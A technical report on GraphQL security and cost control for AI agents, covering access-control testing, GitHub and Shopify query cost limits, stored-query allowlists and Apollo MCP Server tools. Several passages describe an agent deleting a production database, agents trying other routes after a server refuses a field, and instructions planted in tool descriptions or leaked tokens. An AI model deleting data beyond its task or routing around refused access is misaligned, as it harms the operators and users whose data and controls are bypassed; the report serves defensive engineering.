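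A week later, Giroux (2024) replied to Bessey in *Why, after 8 years, I still like GraphQL*. Giroux, who has worked on API platforms at GitHub, Shopify and Netflix, argues that authorization is hard in every style of API. In Bessey's example, a caller may see another user's handle but not their email address. Giroux points out that a REST endpoint for users would need the same distinction. Bessey also describes a list of blocked users in which even the handle should be hidden. Giroux would give that list its own type without a `handle` field, so that callers can't request one. Many programmers mistakenly reuse a general type because it already exists. Giroux accepts that permission checks can slow requests by multiplying with the number of items, but says this also happens in REST.

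Giroux is right that a business has the same number of rules whichever API it chooses. Foreman should have confined its users to their own organisations whichever interface they used. But a forgotten rule matters more in GraphQL, because callers can look for the field it leaves unprotected. If Saleor had served its staff pages through a fixed endpoint that returned only the order's number, date, status and total, the missing rule on `lines` would have done no harm there.

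The two also disagree less than their titles suggest. Giroux considers storing the permitted queries in advance essential and would not choose GraphQL for a public API. When a provider accepts only stored queries, callers can't write their own to reach data by a new route, so each query works much like a fixed endpoint. A stored query that takes an identifier still needs an access check on the object, because the caller can supply someone else's identifier.

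### How GraphQLer finds access flaws

Security testers call that last flaw an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which the server returns or changes an object for anyone who supplies its identifier. A scanner that tries one operation at a time will usually miss it, because it has no other user's object to request. *GraphQLer* (Tsai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that creates the object first.

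GraphQLer reads the schema through introspection and guesses from names which operations depend on which. In one example, a `createWallet` mutation requires a currency identifier, accepts a user identifier, and returns a wallet. GraphQLer infers that it needs a currency before it can create a wallet, and that any operation that takes a wallet identifier can come afterwards. It labels mutations as creating, updating or deleting by looking for verbs in their names and descriptions. During a test, it saves every object the server returns and uses the identifiers in later requests.

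To look for IDOR, the tool needs login tokens for two users, say Alice and Bob. It creates a note as Alice and then repeats the rest of the chain as Bob, trying to read, change or delete the note. If Bob receives data or a success message, GraphQLer raises an alert. A second kind of chain creates an object, deletes it and tries to read it again, because some services only mark an object as deleted and keep returning it.

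Tsai and colleagues tested the tool on 21 APIs: 11 public ones, five commercial platforms including GitLab and Yelp, two applications with known flaws, and three small APIs they built with deliberate flaws. They compared it mainly with ZAP, a widely used security scanner, and EvoMaster, a research tool that evolves its test inputs. They measured coverage as the share of operations that returned data without an error at least once.

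| Tool | Mean coverage of the 11 public APIs | IDOR flaws found, of 5 | Readable after deletion, of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphQLer | 85.5% | 5 | 1 |
| EvoMaster | 29.3% | 0 | 0 |
| ZAP | 21.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Schemathesis | Not measured | 0 | 0 |
| GraphQL-Cop | Not measured | 0 | 0 |

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the other tools scored zero because they do not attempt such chains. ZAP did better on flaws that a single request can expose, finding two of the three kinds of injection that GraphQLer confirmed on one of the purpose-built APIs. GraphQLer's perfect scores for IDOR and deletion come from APIs that its developers wrote, with at most nine operations each. The better outside evidence comes from a test on a version of Saleor with a different published flaw, where GraphQLer identified all four mutations with broken access control.

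On the API with five IDOR flaws, GraphQLer gave 11 alerts, six of them false positives. Four of the six concerned things that were not operations, and a filter can remove these automatically. The other two concerned operations that list notes and orders. These did show Alice's data to Bob, but Tsai and colleagues counted them as false positives because a person would have to judge whether the lists were meant to be private. A scanner cannot determine that from a schema. The tool raised 11 more alerts across the public and commercial APIs, eight of them at a financial company, and an analyst would have to check these too.

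GraphQLer's method also reveals little about leaks through alternative routes. The five flaws it found were in simple operations such as `getNote` and `deleteOrder`, which take an identifier but don't check who owns the object. Finding a leak like Saleor's `lines` requires knowing that a field refused on one route should also be refused on another.

### Typed tools and broad credentials

An agent with a GraphQL query tool can use every route in the schema, and it may find the unguarded ones without any hostile instruction. If the server refuses `orders`, an agent trying to finish its task may try `customers`. Language models are good at this kind of search. *PREDIQL* (Liu, Marefat and colleagues, 2025) had models write test queries, read the error messages and try again. They reached on average 16% more of the tested APIs than established tools did.

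A typed tool removes most of those routes. If `list_recent_orders` always runs the same query and returns only dates and totals, the agent cannot use it to fetch `lines`. The developer can read the tool's whole output in a minute and test a dozen such tools in an afternoon.

Fixed interfaces leak too, so their output still needs to be checked. In *Hacking Chess.com and Accessing 50 Million Customer Records*, Curry examined the API behind the site's mobile app. Each request was signed, and the server rejected any that had been altered. But the API exposed a token that worked as a login, and with an administrator's token Curry could enter the site's administrative console. *Issue 121* of an API security newsletter classes the flaw as excessive data exposure and advises providers to define each response and keep it to the minimum. If a typed tool passes on such a response, the token enters the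 text the model reads, and a prompt injection could then cause the agent to send it to someone.

A narrow tool can still leak data if its credential is too broad. Suppose a support agent has a typed tool, `get_order`, whose only parameter is an order number. The tool logs in with a company account that may read every order. If a customer sends the agent another customer's order number, every check in the API passes, even if every field is guarded perfectly, because the checks test the company account's permissions rather than the customer's. The customer then obtains the other order. This is the same flaw as in `getNote`, and replacing a query tool with typed tools does not fix it.

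The check has to apply to the person the agent is acting for. The simplest way is for the tool to use that person's own token, so that the API's existing rules apply. If the tool must use a company account, the tool itself has to check that the order belongs to that person. It should take the person's identity from the login session and never from a parameter that the model fills in. Praetorian, another security firm, describes a GraphQL API with the same flaw for human callers, where the access check used a username supplied by the caller instead of the identity in the session.

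Developers can use GraphQLer's test on their own agents by creating an order as Alice, opening a session as Bob, and calling each tool directly with Alice's order number. Calling the tools directly matters because a model that refuses to fetch the order once may fetch it when a customer words the request differently.

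## Limiting the cost of a query: GitHub's GraphQL API

A query can overload the server even if the caller has permission to read every field in it. A provider that accepts only trusted documents can measure each query before the app that uses it is released. GitHub cannot do this for its public GraphQL API, so it estimates the work in each query from the text and deducts the estimate from the caller's hourly allowance.

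### Nesting, aliases and batches

GraphQL schemas often contain loops. On GitHub, a repository has issues, and each issue has a field for its repository. Cha, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis*, used that loop to build a query whose answer grows much faster than its text. A shortened version reads:

```
query {
  repository(owner: "nodejs", name: "node") {
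    issues(first: 100) {
      nodes {
        repository {
          issues(first: 100) {
            nodes { title }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server fetches 100 issues, goes from each one back to the repository, and fetches the same 100 issues again, so the reply can contain 10,000 titles. Another round adds a few lines to the query and multiplies the number of titles by 100. Cha and colleagues cite an earlier survey which found that more than 80% of commercial or large open-source schemas allowed replies that grow exponentially with the length of the query.

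A shallow query can also require a lot of work from the server. An alias gives a field another name in the reply, so a caller can request the same field several times in one query. GraphQL's security guide gives the example of a query that requests the same user's friends 100 times, as `friends1`, `friends2` and so on, with only the friends' names each time. Some servers also accept a batch of queries in a single request.

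A provider that limits only the number of requests counts a heavy query the same as a query for one title. In February 2020, Cha and colleagues read the documentation of 30 public GraphQL APIs. Three limited callers only by the number of requests, and 22 had no documented rate limits or other protection against heavy queries. The documentation for the other five described analysing queries or responses.

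### From depth limits to a cost formula

The simplest defence is a depth limit, which makes the server reject any query that nests too many levels. A breadth limit caps the number of aliases or top-level fields, and a batch limit caps the number of queries in one request. The server can easily check all these limits before running a query, but they don't account for the length of lists. Three nested lists of 100 items each can return a million objects, while a query that follows ten single objects in a row returns ten. The business review site Yelp rejected queries with more than four levels of nesting, but Cha and colleagues point out that callers could still build resource-intensive queries from large nested lists.

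GraphQL therefore recommends a separate, lower limit for nested lists. But limits on a query's shape can't account for one field taking far more work than another. To account for that, a provider has to give each field a weight and add up the weights, a method called static cost analysis. It is static because it uses only the query and the schema, without contacting the database.

Cha and colleagues define the cost of a query recursively. Let *w* be the weight of a field, *n* the largest number of items its list can contain, and *q* the part of the query inside the field's braces:

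```
field with nothing inside:      cost = w
field that returns one object:  cost = w + cost(q)
field that returns a list:      cost = w + n × cost(q)
two fields side by side:        cost = cost(first) + cost(second)
```

The analysis takes *n* from an argument such as `first: 20`. If the caller gave no such argument, it uses the provider's default maximum for that list.

The query for open issues at the start of this report's comparison of REST and GraphQL asked for 20 issues with up to five labels each. To apply the formula, we give weight 1 to every field that returns objects and weight 0 to plain values such as `title`, then work outward from the innermost field. The `nodes` field inside `labels` counts as 1, and `labels` adds its own 1, so `labels` totals 2. Twenty issues make that 40, and the `nodes`, `issues` and `repository` fields above them add 1 each. The server may therefore have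 to run 43 resolvers that return objects.

That figure measures the server's work. To bound the size of the reply, Cha and colleagues change the rule for lists to *n* × (*w* + cost(*q*)), because each item in a list takes up space. By this rule, the same query can return up to 142 objects: one repository, 20 issues, 100 labels, and 21 connections, which are the wrapper objects GitHub puts around its lists.

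Connections often cause errors in such estimates. The caller writes `first: 20` on `issues`, but the list is in the `nodes` field one level down. Unless the analysis applies that limit to `nodes`, it has to use a guess for the list's length.

### What 51 points buy

GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* uses a simpler version of this sum. It counts only the requests needed to fetch each connection, as if every list were full. It then divides the total by 100 and rounds to the nearest whole number of points, with a minimum of one.

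GitHub's worked example asks for a user's first 100 repositories, the first 50 issues in each, and the first 60 labels on each issue. GitHub makes one request for the list of repositories, one per repository for its issues, and one per issue for its labels. The number of nodes, meaning the items in those lists, follows from the same figures:

| List | Requests to fetch it | Possible nodes |
|---|---|---|
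| Repositories | 1 | 100 |
| Issues | 100 | 5,000 |
| Labels | 5,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 5,101 | 305,100 |

The query uses 51 points. A user normally has 5,000 points an hour, enough to run it 98 times and request nearly 30 million nodes in total. An agent that runs in GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, and uses the token supplied there normally has 1,000 points an hour for each repository, enough to run the query 19 times.

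The length of the innermost lists does not affect how many points a query uses. If the caller asked for 100 labels per issue instead of 60, GitHub would still make 5,101 requests and the query would still use 51 points. The looping query above can return 10,100 issues for a single point because it needs only 101 requests. GitHub therefore also limits each call to 500,000 nodes and requires every connection to have a `first` or `last` value between 1 and 100. With 100 labels per issue, the worked example could return 505,100 nodes, so GitHub would reject it. GitHub would also reject the looping query if it had a third round, because it could then return more than a million nodes.

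Because of rounding, splitting a large query into many small ones uses more points. A caller could fetch the same data by listing the repositories first and then sending one query per repository. Each of those queries needs 51 requests, which round up to one point, so the total is 101 points instead of 51. A caller who also fetched each issue's labels separately would send 5,101 queries at one point each and run out of budget just before finishing. An agent that explores step by step works in much the same way, so it can use up its budget even though each query looks harmless.

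In addition to using the estimate, GitHub stops any request that takes longer than ten seconds. Each timeout now also uses up part of the caller's hourly budget, according to GitHub's *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025). GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) describes a further cap on the resources that one query may consume while it runs. If a query exceeds the cap, GitHub returns the results so far with an error. GitHub does not publish the exact threshold, but it warns against using large `first` values in several connections at once, which its own 51-point example does. The 98 calls an hour are therefore a maximum, and some of them may return only part of the data.

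GitHub also limits short bursts of requests. A caller can run at most 100 requests at once across both of GitHub's APIs, and GraphQL requests can use at most 60 seconds of processor time per minute. GitHub suggests estimating processor time from response time. By that estimate, a caller could make about six 51-point calls a minute if each took nearly ten seconds.

### How accurate the estimates are

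Cha and colleagues tested their analysis on 10,000 pairs of queries and responses, half from GitHub and half from Yelp. A program generated the queries at random from the two schemas, and the researchers compared each estimated cost with the actual response. No estimate was too low. The median query took three milliseconds to analyse, so a provider can check queries as they arrive.

The researchers also compared their estimates of response size on the GitHub data with those of three open-source libraries. Their own median overestimate was 19%, against 634% for one library. That library could not read arguments such as `first: 5`, so the researchers had to set it to assume that every paged list held 100 items, GitHub's maximum. A provider that used it would reject many harmless queries or set its threshold so high that the check did little. More dangerously, the other two libraries treated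 a list without a paging argument as a single object, and about 64% of their estimates were too low.

GitHub's own analysis had a similar flaw when the study began. Cha and colleagues sent it a query that asked for an exponentially large result through lists without paging arguments. GitHub underestimated how much work the query would take, accepted it, and ran it until it reached the time limit. The researchers reported the flaw and GitHub fixed it. They considered the risk to GitHub minimal because of the time limit, so a time limit is worth keeping even when the estimate seems reliable.

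The guarantee against underestimates also depends on the resolvers returning no more items than the query allows, because analyzing the query text can't correct for a server that returns more. In early experiments, two of Yelp's review fields ignored the caller's limit and could return longer lists, which Yelp confirmed was a bug.

The estimates were much looser for Yelp, which often had fewer items than a query requested. The estimated response size exceeded the actual size by less than 50% for 84% of GitHub queries, but for only 30% of Yelp queries. To avoid harming the two services, the test left out mutations and any query with an estimated cost above 1,000, so it contains few of the very large queries that providers most want to stop.

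### Shopify's refunds and learned estimates

A worst-case estimate counts data that may not exist. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, corrects for this in its Admin API. It calculates a requested cost from the query's text before running it, then calculates the actual cost from the results and refunds the difference. In its engineers' example, a query for the first five products that are low in stock has a requested cost of seven points. Only one product matches, so the actual cost is four points and Shopify refunds three.

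The refund does not weaken the protection, because the caller must have enough points for the requested cost before the query starts. Yelp also adjusted its charges after execution, but according to Cha and colleagues it did not check the full estimate first. A caller could therefore greatly exceed a small remaining quota with one complex query.

| | GitHub GraphQL API | Shopify GraphQL Admin API |
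|---|---|---|
| Normal budget | 5,000 points an hour per user | 100 to 2,000 points a second per app and store, depending on the plan |
| Largest single query | 500,000 possible nodes | 1,000 points |
| Charge after a query runs | Extra points for a timeout | Refund of unused cost |
| Large exports | Split into pages | Bulk operations, without the usual cost limits |

The two companies count points differently, so their budgets are not comparable. By default, Shopify counts one point for an object and none for plain values, and it calculates a connection's cost from its `first` or `last` argument. Originally, a connection cost two points plus one for each item requested. In early 2024, Shopify switched to a roughly logarithmic scale, as its staff explain in *Unexpectedly Low GraphQL Query Cost in Shopify Admin API*, a thread on its developer forum. A list of 100 products now costs about 11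 points, down from 102. The developer who started the thread had expected a query for 250 product variants and their stock records to cost 503 points, but Shopify counted 25.

Shopify made the change to let developers fetch more data. But staff in the thread said they did not think the company published the exact formula, so a developer can no longer calculate from a query's text how much it will count against the limit. Shopify does return that amount with each response, and an agent's tool could use it to decide whether the next query would fit within the limit.

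Another way to deal with half-empty lists is to learn how full they usually are. *Learning GraphQL Query Costs* (Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a query that asks for up to 100 programming languages used in a repository that uses five. Static analysis of the whole query predicts up to 118 objects, but the response contains 23.

Mavroudeas and colleagues trained a model on more than 100,000 GitHub responses and 30,000 from Yelp. Its inputs included how often each field appeared, the shape of the query, and the static estimate. On GitHub, the model's average error was 8.2 objects, compared with 31.5 for static analysis. On Yelp, it was 60.7, compared with 14,180.5. The average Yelp response contained only about 1,300 objects, so the static estimate was little use for predicting load there.

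Unlike the static analysis, the learned estimate can be too low. In simulations that accepted or rejected queries against a budget, up to 6% of accepted GitHub queries exceeded the budget, by as much as 80%. For Yelp the figures were 15% and slightly more than 100%. Because an attacker would look for such queries, Mavroudeas and colleagues tested how the learned estimate changed when the static bound of an otherwise ordinary query rose to a huge value. The estimate also rose steeply at first, but then levelled off, because that type of model extrapolates poorly beyond its training data.

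A provider can get most of the benefit of both methods by using the static bound to reject queries and the learned estimate to set prices or plan capacity. Someone still has to choose a weight for each field in the static bound. *Enhancing GraphQL Security by Detecting Malicious Queries Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the schema and sets the weights and a threshold. This could save a lot of work on a large schema, which has thousands of fields. But if the model sets a weight too low, queries that should be rejected could pass the check, even if the rest of the formula has been proved correct.

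### Agents that retry, split and run in parallel

Everything so far applies to an agent's query as well as a person's, because the estimate depends on the query's text and not on who wrote it. It is harder to decide what to do after a rejection and what to count across a whole task.

When GitHub stops a request after ten seconds, the error message states only that GitHub could not respond in time. An agent has to guess which part of the query to shorten, and it loses more points each time a wrong guess times out. *CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) describes a gate for agents that write Cypher, a query language for graph databases. Before a query runs, the gate retrieves the query's execution plan from the database, which includes an estimate of how many rows each step will produce. If the total exceeds a threshold, the gate rejects the query, identifies the step responsible, and suggests a change,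 such as a maximum length for a search along paths of any length.

This lets an agent rewrite a rejected query at once. Tomczak also limits automatic repair to three attempts. Across five language models, the best repair method fixed between 81% and 95% of queries that had invalid syntax or did not fit the schema. These figures do not cover queries that the gate rejected because they would use too many resources.

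Rate-limit errors need different treatment, because rewriting the query does not help once the budget is used up. When a caller exceeds GitHub's hourly budget, the response still has status code 200, which normally means success, and the error is in the body. A tool that checks only the code would pass the error on as if it were an answer. GitHub also specifies how long callers should wait before trying again and warns that it may ban integrations that ignore this. Waiting is simple to program, so developers should build it into the tool instead of relying on the model to do it. The tool should also label partial results clearly, because an agent asked how many issues are open may otherwise count a list that GitHub cut short.

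Any limit that applies to one query at a time is weaker when a system splits its work across several queries or runs them in parallel. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compares systems that answer questions by writing SQL. In a sample of 50 questions, one of them, FlexSQL, ran a median of 20 database queries per question, all of which could pass a per-query check. FlexSQL drafts four plans and, for each one, runs separate queries to explore the tables before writing the final query.

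*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gave agents from 14 models read-only SQL access to the records of a simulated food delivery company, 7.5 billion rows in all, and set them 210 tasks such as forecasting costs and finding fraud. The benchmark capped each query at 20 GiB scanned (about 21 gigabytes) but did not limit the number of queries. Over 9,869 runs, the agents scanned 986 TiB, which cost $6,160 at the database provider's list price. The average run scanned about 100 GiB, five times the cap on a single query. In a minority of runs, query after query scanned just under the cap. The most expensive run cost $11.36, as much as about 93 queries at the full 20 GiB.

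Some splitting was legitimate. The researchers' own solution to one task divides a calculation into two queries because a single query would exceed the cap. But much of the spending was wasted. Muse Spark 1.3 scanned more data than any other model and spent 57% of its database money on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100. The researchers limited each run to 500 model turns to stop agents looping without progress, and 56 runs reached that limit. Choosing a cheaper model did not necessarily save much either, since GPT-6 Luna cost six cents a task in model fees but 65 cents in database charges.

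An agent therefore needs a limit on each query and a budget for the whole task, shared by all its parallel workers. GitHub's hourly limit comes close to this because it adds up the points from all of a user's queries. But every app acting on the user's behalf draws on the same 5,000 points, so one app can use up the points another needs. Shopify avoids this by giving each app its own budget for each shop.

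An agent's operator pays for all the text the model reads, so long responses add a cost that none of these formulas measure. GitHub's 51-point example can return 300,000 labels. At only ten tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the reply would be three million tokens long, too much for the agent to read usefully. Plain values add no points at GitHub or Shopify, so a query for every issue's title scores the same as one for every issue's full text. The extra text can make up most of an agent's bill, whereas in a conventional app it mostly just uses more bandwidth.

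Tomitsuka and colleagues handled this by showing the model only the first 50 rows of each result and saving up to a million rows in a file that the agent could analyse with code, much as CasJobs let astronomers keep large results in a personal database. A GraphQL tool can do the same, and it can also estimate the length of a response before running the query. Multiplying the estimated number of objects by the typical length of the requested fields would give a figure accurate enough to warn an agent that it is about to request a million words.

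### Five points for any mutation

GitHub also limits points per minute, using a separate set of point values. A GraphQL request without mutations uses one point, and a request with mutations uses five, however many it contains. Adding an emoji reaction uses as many points as deleting an issue. The limit is 2,000 points a minute, enough for 400 requests with mutations. GitHub has a stricter limit of about 80 requests a minute for creating content, but that mainly restrains spam, and an agent can do serious damage without creating anything.

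The point values are sensible for their purpose, which is to protect the servers. Shopify counts a mutation as ten points by default for the same reason. Its engineers explain that a mutation changes databases and indexes, and may trigger emails and messages to other systems. But deleting one record may take a server less work than listing a hundred. Cha and colleagues note that their measure of response size ignores how much data a mutation changes. If a mutation deletes a thousand records and returns only a confirmation, its estimated response is tiny.

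A provider could count each deletion heavily against an agent's rate limit, which would slow down an agent that was deleting records in a loop. This would not help when a single deletion does the damage, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's production database through the GraphQL API of its hosting provider, Railway. To control the consequences of a call as well as how often calls happen, the provider has to check before running it how many records it would change and whether anyone could restore them.

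Argo-Bench measures the difference, because its agents act on their findings and a simulator calculates the financial result. In one task, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the yearly budget for courier bonuses, which the company paid to avoid the higher rates it has to offer when couriers are scarce. GPT-6 Astra analysed the data carefully but cut the bonuses that attracted the fewest hours of work, and its plan lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 cut the bonuses that did least to avoid the higher rates and saved $3.09 million. Across the benchmark, the two models' database costs differed by an average of 21 cents a task.

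## Accepting only stored queries: trusted documents and the agent tools made from them

GitHub has to estimate how much work each query will take because outsiders write the queries and GitHub first sees them when they arrive. If a company's GraphQL API serves only its own apps, its developers wrote every query those apps send. The server can therefore take the simpler approach of keeping a list of these queries, called trusted documents, and refusing all others.

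### From source code to allowlist

A developer writes each query in full in the app's source code, with variables for the values that change between requests. When the company builds a new release, a program collects the queries and computes a hash of each one, a short code that depends on every character of the text. It saves each query under its hash in a store that the server can read. The released app then sends the hash instead of the query. To list the open issues in a repository, it might send:

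```
{
  "documentId": "sha256:9c41...",
  "variables": { "owner": "octocat", "name": "Hello-World" }
}
```

The server looks up the hash, finds the query and runs it with these variables. *Going to Production*, a guide for GraphQL.js, a widely used JavaScript version of GraphQL, tells developers to reject any request that has no hash or whose hash isn't in the store. An attacker can easily write a new query and compute its hash, but the server can't run the query because it has no text stored under that hash.

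Even a difference in spacing changes a query's hash, so the build program and the server have to format queries identically. GraphQL's *Trusted documents (allowlist)* recommends a check that makes the build fail if the app contains a query that isn't in the store. Without that check, the company may not notice a missing query until the app stops working for customers. The company also has to keep old queries in the store for as long as people use old versions of the app.

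If a server accepts only queries from a stored list, limits on query depth and cost can become a concern only during development, and the schema doesn't need to be hidden, according to the GraphQL.js documentation. The company also knows exactly which fields its apps use. The server still has to check that the caller may access any object whose identifier is passed in a variable.

Variables can also cause heavy load. GraphQL's *Trusted documents* describes a stored query that takes the length of a list as a variable, which an attacker sets to 999,999,999. The server still needs a maximum list length. The same page suggests writing as many values as possible into the query itself, where the caller can't change them.

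The online fashion retailer Zalando also uses its allowlist to manage schema changes. Developers can label a new field `@draft`, and a check then blocks any query that uses the field from being stored. Because production accepts only stored queries, no released app can depend on the field. Developers can therefore deploy it to production and still change it at will, as Zalando's *GraphQL persisted queries and Schema stability* (2022) explains.

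### Facebook's stored queries

Facebook began storing queries to make its phone apps faster. According to Facebook's 2017 announcement *Relay Modern*, the apps had been assembling queries from pieces of text and uploading them over slow mobile connections. Some queries grew to tens of thousands of lines, and every phone with the same app sent largely the same ones. The app teams saved the queries on Facebook's servers during development and replaced them in the apps with short identifiers. *Relay Modern* reports that this greatly reduced network traffic and made the apps much faster, but does not mention security.

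Stubailo (2016), in *5 benefits of static GraphQL queries*, had already described the security benefit. In development, Facebook's server accepted any query. When developers deployed their code, Facebook saved every query in it to a database, and in production the server ran only those queries. Stubailo presented this as an answer to developers who worried that malicious clients would send resource-intensive queries.

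Meta (formerly Facebook) still identifies its queries this way. Zeng's conference slides from May 2026, *The 40,000-field query*, report 500,000 stored documents in 24 hours. An app may have only about 100 queries, but Meta has dozens of apps, each with versions for different operating systems and devices, and releases new versions every two weeks. The example news feed query in the slides has 40,000 fields.

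Half a million entries are too many to review one by one, so reviewers can realistically check only the source code from which the build produces them. The allowlist is therefore only as trustworthy as the people and programs that can change that code or publish to the store.

### Automatic persisted queries

In December 2017 Apollo GraphQL, a company that makes GraphQL software, released a way to save the same bandwidth without a build step. *Improve GraphQL Performance with Automatic Persisted Queries* (Hingston, 2017) explains that the client first sends only a query's hash. If the server has no query stored under that hash, it requests the full text, runs the query and stores the text under the hash for next time.

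Automatic persisted queries do not block any queries, because an attacker can go through the same steps. The server requests the text of the malicious query, the attacker supplies it, and the server runs it.

Developers often call trusted documents "persisted queries" too, so a team can believe it has an allowlist when it has only a cache. Apollo's router, the server that receives GraphQL requests and passes them to the services behind it, enforces an allowlist only if the operator turns automatic persisted queries off. Apollo GraphQL's *Safelisting with Persisted Queries* describes four settings:

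| Router setting | Query not on the list | Listed query sent as full text |
|---|---|---|
| Allow operation IDs | Runs | Runs |
| Audit mode | Runs, and the router logs it | Runs |
| Safelisting | Rejected | Runs |
| Safelisting with IDs only | Rejected | Rejected |

Only the last two settings provide protection. Audit mode helps a company prepare for them, because its log shows which queries the developers forgot to register.

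### Public APIs and agents

An allowlist does not suit a public API such as GitHub's. Outside developers choose a GraphQL API partly so that they can write queries the provider never thought of. Relay's *Production Setup* says that with stored queries, even attackers can send only what the app itself sends, "just like REST". For outside developers, this restriction would remove GraphQL's main advantage. Hingston adds that the provider would have to make every outside developer run a build step whenever they shipped an app. Someone would also have to review the queries, because a provider that registered them all automatically would again be trusting strangers.

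A company runs its own agent and issues the agent's credentials, as it does for its own app. But if the model writes queries during a task, the company doesn't know them in advance, just as GitHub doesn't know an outsider's queries in advance. To use trusted documents, the company's developers have to write the agent's queries beforehand, so that the model only chooses a query and fills in the variables. Some agent tools now work this way.

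### Turning a query into a tool

Apollo MCP Server is a program that stands between an agent and a GraphQL API. A developer gives it stored operations, and it offers each one to the agent as a tool. The operations can come from files, from a list of persisted queries, or from a collection that the team edits on Apollo's website. Here is the earlier query for open issues, written as an operation file:

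```
# List the titles and labels of open issues in a repository
query ListOpenIssues(
  # The account that owns the repository
  $owner: String!
  # The name of the repository
  $name: String!
  # How many issues to return, from 1 to 100
  $limit: Int! = 20
) {
  repository(owner: $owner, name: $name) {
    issues(states: OPEN, first: $limit) {
      nodes {
        title
        labels(first: 5) {
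          nodes { name }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

By the rules in Apollo GraphQL's *Define MCP Tools*, this file produces a tool called `ListOpenIssues`. The comment at the top becomes the tool's description, and each variable becomes a parameter. The agent receives this input schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "owner": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The account that owns the repository"
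    },
    "name": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The name of the repository"
    },
    "limit": {
      "type": "integer",
      "description": "How many issues to return, from 1 to 100",
      "default": 20
    }
  },
  "required": ["owner", "name"]
}
```

An exclamation mark in the query means the value can't be null. The schema requires `owner` and `name`, but not `limit`, because it has a default. To call the tool, the model supplies `octocat` and `Hello-World`. It can't fetch closed issues or the text of an issue, because the developer fixed those parts of the query.

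The generated schema can omit restrictions the developer intended. GraphQL's `Int` type can't specify a range, so "from 1 to 100" is only advice to the model, and a limit of 5,000 fits the schema. GitHub would reject that limit, but an API without a maximum might try to return 5,000 issues. For an API's custom types, such as a date format, the schema accepts any value unless someone writes a rule for it.

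Sending null for a variable can also have a different effect from leaving it out. Suppose a variable allows null and its default restricts a search to active customers. If the model leaves the variable out, the API applies the default, but if the model sends null, that overrides the default and the API may search all customers. Both calls are valid, and a model could easily treat them as the same.

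Developers can also save a value for a variable in a collection on Apollo's website, and the server then uses that value in every call, whatever the model sends. A developer could use this to confine a tool to one repository. But if someone forgets to remove a test value, such as product number 1234, the tool will return that product whichever one the agent asks for.

### Where the checks happen

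When the agent calls a tool, Apollo MCP Server looks for a stored operation with that name and rejects the call if it finds none. Otherwise, it sends the stored text and the model's values to the GraphQL API, which checks both. The server does not check the values against the input schema it generated, or check an operation against the API's schema before offering it as a tool.

This is safe if the API validates requests properly, as GraphQL servers normally do. But an operation that selects a deleted field still appears in the agent's tool list and fails only when the agent calls it. The agent may then waste several attempts on different arguments, although none could work.

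The tool's name is also a weaker identifier than a hash. A hash belongs to one exact text, so an app that sends the same hash tomorrow will run the same query or get an error, but an agent that calls `ListOpenIssues` will run whatever query has that name by then. Apollo MCP Server picks up changes to its sources without a restart, and Apollo GraphQL warns that there is no automatic comparison or approval step. Changes to a collection on the website can take up to a minute to reach agents.

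The model also reads the names and descriptions of tools and their parameters, so an attacker who can edit the source could add an instruction to a description without changing any query. A developer can set a tool's main description in the server's configuration, but this does not protect the parameter descriptions. Apollo GraphQL's *Apollo MCP Server Security Audit* (2026) advises teams to restrict who can edit the sources and to compare the live tool list with an approved copy after every change.

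A company could also turn on safelisting in the router behind the MCP server. The router would then reject any edited operation until its new text was on the allowlist. This helps only if the people who can edit the tools can't also edit the allowlist.

### Scopes for individual tools

An operator can require extra scopes for a particular tool. In one of Apollo's examples, a token needs the scope `alerts:write` to create an alert, and both `alerts:write` and `admin` to delete one. If the token lacks a scope, the server refuses the call and lists the missing scopes, so the agent's client can ask the user for more access. A user in the middle of a task may well agree without much thought.

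These rules are optional. According to Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server*, any valid token can call a tool that has no rule of its own. Operators maintain the rules by hand and list them by tool name, and the server doesn't warn them when a rule matches no tool. If a developer renames `DeleteAlert` to `RemoveAlert` and doesn't update the rule, the renamed tool no longer requires `admin`. By default, the server runs as a local process on the user's machine, where the rules have no effect.

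Scopes apply to tools, not objects, so a token that allows its holder to delete one alert can pass this check for any alert. The API has to decide which alerts the caller may delete, and it needs the caller's identity to do so. By default, Apollo MCP Server passes the caller's token on to the API. Lawrence (2026) acknowledges in *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* that the MCP specification forbids this because the token was not issued for that API. But if the operator turns off this forwarding, the API no longer receives the caller's identity, and Apollo has not yet built a way to exchange the token for one issued for the API. An operator who switches to a shared company account to comply with the specification could create the flaw described earlier, in which the API checks the account's permissions instead of the customer's.

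### Labels for reading and destroying

MCP tools can have labels that describe their effects. A read-only label means the tool changes nothing, and a destructive label means it may delete or overwrite something. An agent's client can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but they are only hints, and the MCP server does not use them to block calls.

Apollo MCP Server labels every query as read-only and every mutation as destructive. Adding a comment therefore gets the same label as deleting a project, much as GitHub counts five points for any mutation. If the client asks for confirmation each time, users may get used to clicking "yes" before they reach the deletion. The read-only label can also be wrong, because only convention stops GraphQL queries from writing data. Developers can correct individual labels by hand.

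GitLab, a software hosting service like GitHub, has its developers set the labels for each tool. Its tool for adding comments is labelled as neither read-only nor destructive, which is more accurate than Apollo's default. But GitLab's template for new mutations also has the destructive label turned off. If a developer copies it for a deletion tool and forgets to change the label, the tool will be wrongly labelled as non-destructive, which is a worse error than the unnecessary warnings that Apollo's default tends to produce.

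### Letting the model write operations

Apollo MCP Server also has four tools, all off by default, for agents that write their own operations. The model uses `introspect` and `search` to explore the schema, `validate` to check operations against it, and `execute` to run them.

The `execute` tool is a query tool, so the allowlist no longer limits what the agent can run. The agent can skip `validate`, but this matters little because the API validates the operation anyway. A valid operation can still be harmful or differ from what the user wanted.

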